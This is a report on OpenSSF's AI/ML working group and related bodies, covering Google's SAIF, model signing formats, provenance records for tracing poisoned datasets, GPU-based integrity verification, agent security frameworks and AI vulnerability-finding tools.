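Google had published a plan for recording those steps in April 2024, as part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF). It released SAIF in 2023 as a set of principles for securing AI systems, and explained that year that the first principle is that AI needs strong security foundations, including a supply chain that resists tampering and data poisoning. On OpenSSF's podcast in September 2024, Maruseac described his job at Google as working on SAIF, "mostly on model signing and supply chain integrity for models". OpenSSF's biography of him from his time at Google lists him as co-lead of a SAIF workstream.

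### The case for provenance

Maruseac and eight co-authors wrote *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta et al., April 2024), which argues that training a model is much like building a program. The datasets, training code and framework are the sources, and the model is the finished package. Developers can therefore protect training with methods that already protect software builds, above all provenance, a signed record of what went into an artifact and how it was made.

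Provenance records are especially useful for models because inspecting a model's weights reveals so little. If an attacker breaks into a training platform, or a framework is found to have a bug in its arithmetic, a company can use the records to identify which models it needs to examine and perhaps retrain. Without them, it might have to suspect all of its models.

Google already had a system like this for ordinary software. Its servers run only programs built by an approved system from code that several people had reviewed. In 2021 the company turned the approach into SLSA, which it then donated to OpenSSF. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude from that experience that organisations should improve in small steps, and that the secure option should be the default so that developers do not have to change their habits.

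Training is harder to record than a software build. Datasets often change without a new version number and are too large for people to review after every change. Engineers tend to train in improvised steps and sometimes add data or code to a run already in progress. The higher SLSA levels also require a system outside the developer's control to produce the provenance. For models, that would mean building shared training services that support GPUs and similar chips.

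Chaudhuri and colleagues compare three ways to collect the records:

- The libraries that load data and save models can log what they do. It is hard to cover every route by which a program might read or write a file.
- Engineers can search the low-level logs of all file accesses. These are more complete, but it is often difficult to tell which model or dataset an entry relates to.
- A sandbox can block every input that the developer has not declared, and record the rest. This is the ideal, but the organisation has to make everyone use it.

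Google was exploring the second method and still adopting SLSA for its own models, so the paper is better evidence of what the company's engineers thought would work than of actual results.

The advice to other organisations is less demanding. They should first keep enough records to show where each model came from, who trained it and on what data. Over time, they should sign the models and the records, organise the records so staff can search them during an incident, and share them with other developers.

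Chaudhuri and colleagues left several questions to the industry, including whether to use provenance or an AI "bill of materials", which lists a model's ingredients. They preferred provenance because it also covers how the model is made. By September 2025, when Maruseac spoke on an OpenSSF panel, the choice looked less important because the panel's long-term vision was to generate the ingredient lists automatically from provenance.

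### Google's influence on the working group

Much of the group's main project started at Google, which wrote the first prototype for signing models. Sarah Evans of Dell recalled on OpenSSF's podcast that people working with Sigstore had asked the group whether a tool for signing code could also sign models. The 2024 paper includes plans to build signing into training frameworks and model hubs and to extend it to datasets. Maruseac was still pursuing all of these plans in July 2026, after he had left Google. In April 2025, Google was still presenting model signing as a first step under SAIF.

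Other companies have had real influence, however. NVIDIA and HiddenLayer supplied co-leads for the signing project, and the finished format does not require Sigstore. The charter also gives each member one vote, so Google could not have imposed its design. It seems that Google chose the direction and the other companies made the result usable outside Google.

### The Coalition for Secure AI

Google also helped start the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), after about a year of preparation. *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) announced it in July 2024 with thirteen other founding members, including Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. OASIS Open, a standards organisation, hosts it. Its first three workstreams covered the software supply chain, preparing defenders for AI-related attacks, and governance.

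Both of the working group's leads were involved in the supply chain workstream. Dave LaBianca of Google, who sat on CoSAI's governing board, said on the September 2024 podcast that the idea for the workstream came from conversations with Maruseac, White and others. White also joined the board and became one of the workstream's three leads, with Matt Maloney of Cohere and Andre Elizondo of Wiz.

LaBianca said another body was necessary because groups such as OpenSSF did detailed work on particular problems, but nobody was telling a chief technology officer how to put the pieces together. He gave the example of a company that wants a provenance record to state which regions its training data was allowed for. CoSAI could identify the facts businesses need, and OpenSSF could work out how to record them. Broadly, CoSAI writes guidance for enterprises, while OpenSSF builds open source tools and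 formats. LaBianca expected the two to "bump heads" occasionally.

The clearest product of this arrangement is *Signing ML Artifacts*, the paper Maruseac co-edited. The board of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) approved it on 29 September 2025, and OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced its release on 18 November. CoSAI recommends treating every signature as a claim by a named party. The claim may be that a model has a particular hash, was made by a particular process, or has some other property, such as a test score. Users decide whose claims to accept, and can stop trusting a party that makes a false one.

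The paper sets out three levels of maturity:

| Level | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Signs each model so that users can check its origin and detect changes |
| 2 | Links signatures together to show which models and other components a model came from |
| 3 | Records detailed claims about how it developed the model, and enforces policies on them automatically |

The paper recommends OMS, the working group's format, for signatures. It rejects some alternatives because they scale poorly to large models or tie users to one cloud provider, and others because they do more than signing requires. The assessment was not independent. Maruseac was one of five editors, and the contributors included engineers from NVIDIA, HiddenLayer and IBM. The recommendation mainly shows that a fairly wide group of companies had agreed on a format.

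The paper goes too far in claiming that tools for signing and tracing models make producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" if something fails. A signature can help producers show that a harmful copy is not theirs, but it is evidence against them if the harmful model is theirs.

OpenSSF credits the paper with helping adoption and names IBM and Cohere as adopters. Staff from both companies worked on the paper, and IBM released its signed Granite models the month before it came out. Collaborating on the paper may therefore have persuaded more companies than its publication did.

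CoSAI members have since started on an expanded version that would define maturity levels for supply chain security as a whole, extending SLSA's levels for source code and builds to machine learning. Google has also donated SAIF, the framework under which Maruseac began this work, to CoSAI, an industry body.

### Overlap with other groups

Concern about duplicated work nearly stopped the group in 2023, and it has become more pressing as other organisations have entered the field. In response, the group began a joint meeting every two weeks in late 2025 with CoSAI, several similar groups, and the team developing an AI bill of materials for the SPDX standard.

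Seven organisations, including CoSAI and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, began a more formal effort, Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination (MOSAIC), on 21 April 2026, according to the SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026). According to OWASP's *MOSAIC*, the effort aims to reduce duplicate work, inconsistencies and gaps in AI security guidance. OpenSSF announced in November 2026 that it had joined. One of MOSAIC's main goals is to map who is doing what.

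The Linux Foundation, OpenSSF's parent, has added to the number of groups in this field. It hosts the Agentic AI Foundation, which the working group had not yet contacted when it wrote its report for the first quarter of 2026. It also hosts the Open Secure AI Alliance, which had more than 120 members by August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* describes plans to share open models and tools for defending software and AI agents. These plans overlap with much of the working group's two aims.

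Joint meetings help people discover that they are duplicating each other's work, but nobody there can tell another organisation to stop. Having the same people work in more than one organisation has been more effective. Maruseac and White could keep CoSAI's advice consistent with OpenSSF's software because they worked on both. This is hard to repeat across a dozen bodies, since each one takes up more of the same volunteers' time.

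### Tracing a model's history

Maruseac wants provenance for every dataset and model. With it, a search in GUAC could find the models and agents affected by a bad dataset, even before anyone deploys them, according to the summary of his July 2025 conference talk (SciPy, 2025).

Suppose a company cleans dataset A to make dataset B, then trains model C on B. Another company fine-tunes C to make model D. Each provenance record identifies its inputs and outputs by their hashes, so GUAC can join the records into a chain from A to D. If A turns out to be poisoned, a search starting from it finds both models. But if the second company kept no record, the search finds only C and gives no sign that D exists. A model's absence from the results would therefore be weak evidence that it is safe.

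The result also depends on how detailed the records are. If they list only a dataset's name, a search will miss poisoned examples copied into another dataset. Recording a hash of every example would make those copies traceable, but Chaudhuri and colleagues note that such records would be larger and take more effort to produce.

The SIG on end-to-end provenance is building on Atlas, an Intel system that Marcela Melara of Intel Labs presented on the September 2025 panel. Atlas records signed information at each stage from preparing the data to running the model, and can use protected areas of a processor to make the records harder to forge. The SIG plans to connect Atlas to OMS and to work out how SLSA should apply to models.

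Models tend to have longer histories than ordinary software, so a user who had to check every ancestor of a model might never finish. The SIG is therefore looking at formats in which one party summarises the checks it has made, so that later users can decide how far back to check. This saves work, but those users have to trust whoever wrote the summary.

### Checking models on GPUs

The SIG on GPU-based integrity brings together Intel and Purdue University, where Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry. They also found that authenticating datasets was up to 180 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU. Sentry can produce a separate hash for each layer of a model. Fine-tuning often changes only some layers, so matching hashes would help with provenance by showing that the other layers come from the original model.

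Intel's version runs on Intel GPUs. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) report in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that it cuts the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. The gain may be smaller than this suggests, because they also estimate that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each. At that rate, 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, a 100 GB model would take 36 to 72 seconds.

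Spoczynski and Melara also want to stop an attacker with access to the memory from altering a model after the CPU checks it and before it reaches the GPU. Checking the copy already on the GPU would prevent this. However, their sample PyTorch code hashes the model file and then reads it from disk again to load it, so an attacker could still swap the file between the two reads.

Full protection also depends on hardware that was not yet available. Intel's planned TDX Connect would extend a protected area of the processor to the GPU, and hardware attestation could then cover the check. Spoczynski and Melara list faster hashing and PyTorch integration as working features, and tamper-proof verification as a future one.

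### Securing AI agents

Agents use outside tools and exchange messages with other agents, which creates risks that signing a model does not address. One of the group's SIGs grew out of SAFE-MCP, a framework for analysing the security of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. SAFE-MCP started in fkautz's GitHub account, and the group set up the SIG after a presentation on it. The OpenID Foundation, the security organisation OWASP and the agent project AGNTCY also take part. One of their ideas is to give agents secure identities so they can verify each other.

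By early 2026 the SIG was changing its name because its members also wanted to cover AI programming tools and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. It later settled on SAFE-Framework. The SIG is separate from the SAFE Working Group that members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed in August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* describes the working group as a way for organisations to learn confidentially from each other's AI security incidents and near misses.

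The agent work closest to model signing is sigstore-a2a, a prototype that signs agent cards to make it harder to impersonate another organisation's agent. After a demonstration to the group, the developers donated the code to Sigstore.

### Using AI to find vulnerabilities

The group's other original aim was to use AI to secure ordinary software, but members gave this much less attention while they concentrated on signing. They returned to it after the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams built "cyber reasoning systems", which find and fix vulnerabilities automatically. OpenSSF advised the competition, and after a presentation on the finals, the working group voted unanimously to set up a Cyber Reasoning Systems SIG.

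The SIG collects the software that the competing teams built and aims to combine it into one system that any open source maintainer can use. OpenSSF had accepted the first of these tools, FuzzingBrain, as a sandbox project by early 2026. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members, Added AI Security Resources* (2026) announced in May that OpenSSF had accepted a second, OSS-CRS. Acceptance at this level is an early step and gives little indication of how many bugs maintainers have fixed with the tools.

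Finding more bugs can make maintainers' lives worse if the reports are poor. The SIG wants its tools to produce fewer, more reliable reports, with fixes that maintainers can trust. The OSS Economics SIG has taken up the same problem. It changed direction after the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had good and bad experiences with AI-generated vulnerability reports. It now plans to measure the economic value of AI security agents. A useful measure would have to count both the flaws the agents find and the hours maintainers spend rejecting false reports.

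### Courses, guides and vulnerability disclosure

The group's later written guidance has also been more successful than its first two white papers. In 2025 Sarah Evans presented *Visualizing Secure MLOps*, a guide to the roles, risks and security controls at each stage of developing a model. Dell and Ericsson collaborated on it.

The AI/ML group also worked with OpenSSF's Best Practices working group to produce a free course on using AI securely when writing software. David A. Wheeler announced the course along with OpenSSF's guidance on writing security instructions for AI coding assistants. The course opened on 16 October 2025. In early 2026, the AI/ML group was planning a second course for developers who build AI into their products.

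OpenSSF has continued to add material on AI, but it presents the newer items as the foundation's work and does not specifically credit this group. In May 2026, it and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, another Linux Foundation body, released an e-book for maintainers. In October, OpenSSF (2026) published a guide to using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities, and by December it was offering a free course of the same name. Teams need this kind of help. In a survey OpenSSF supported, 58% of teams said they ship code faster than security reviews can keep up.

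The proposed SIG on disclosing vulnerabilities in AI systems has made the least progress. It was not among the five SIGs in the group's report for the first quarter of 2026. The Open Secure AI Alliance's proposal for sharing incidents would address some of the same problems, but it would not specify whom researchers should contact when they find a flaw in a model, or how long they should wait before publishing it.
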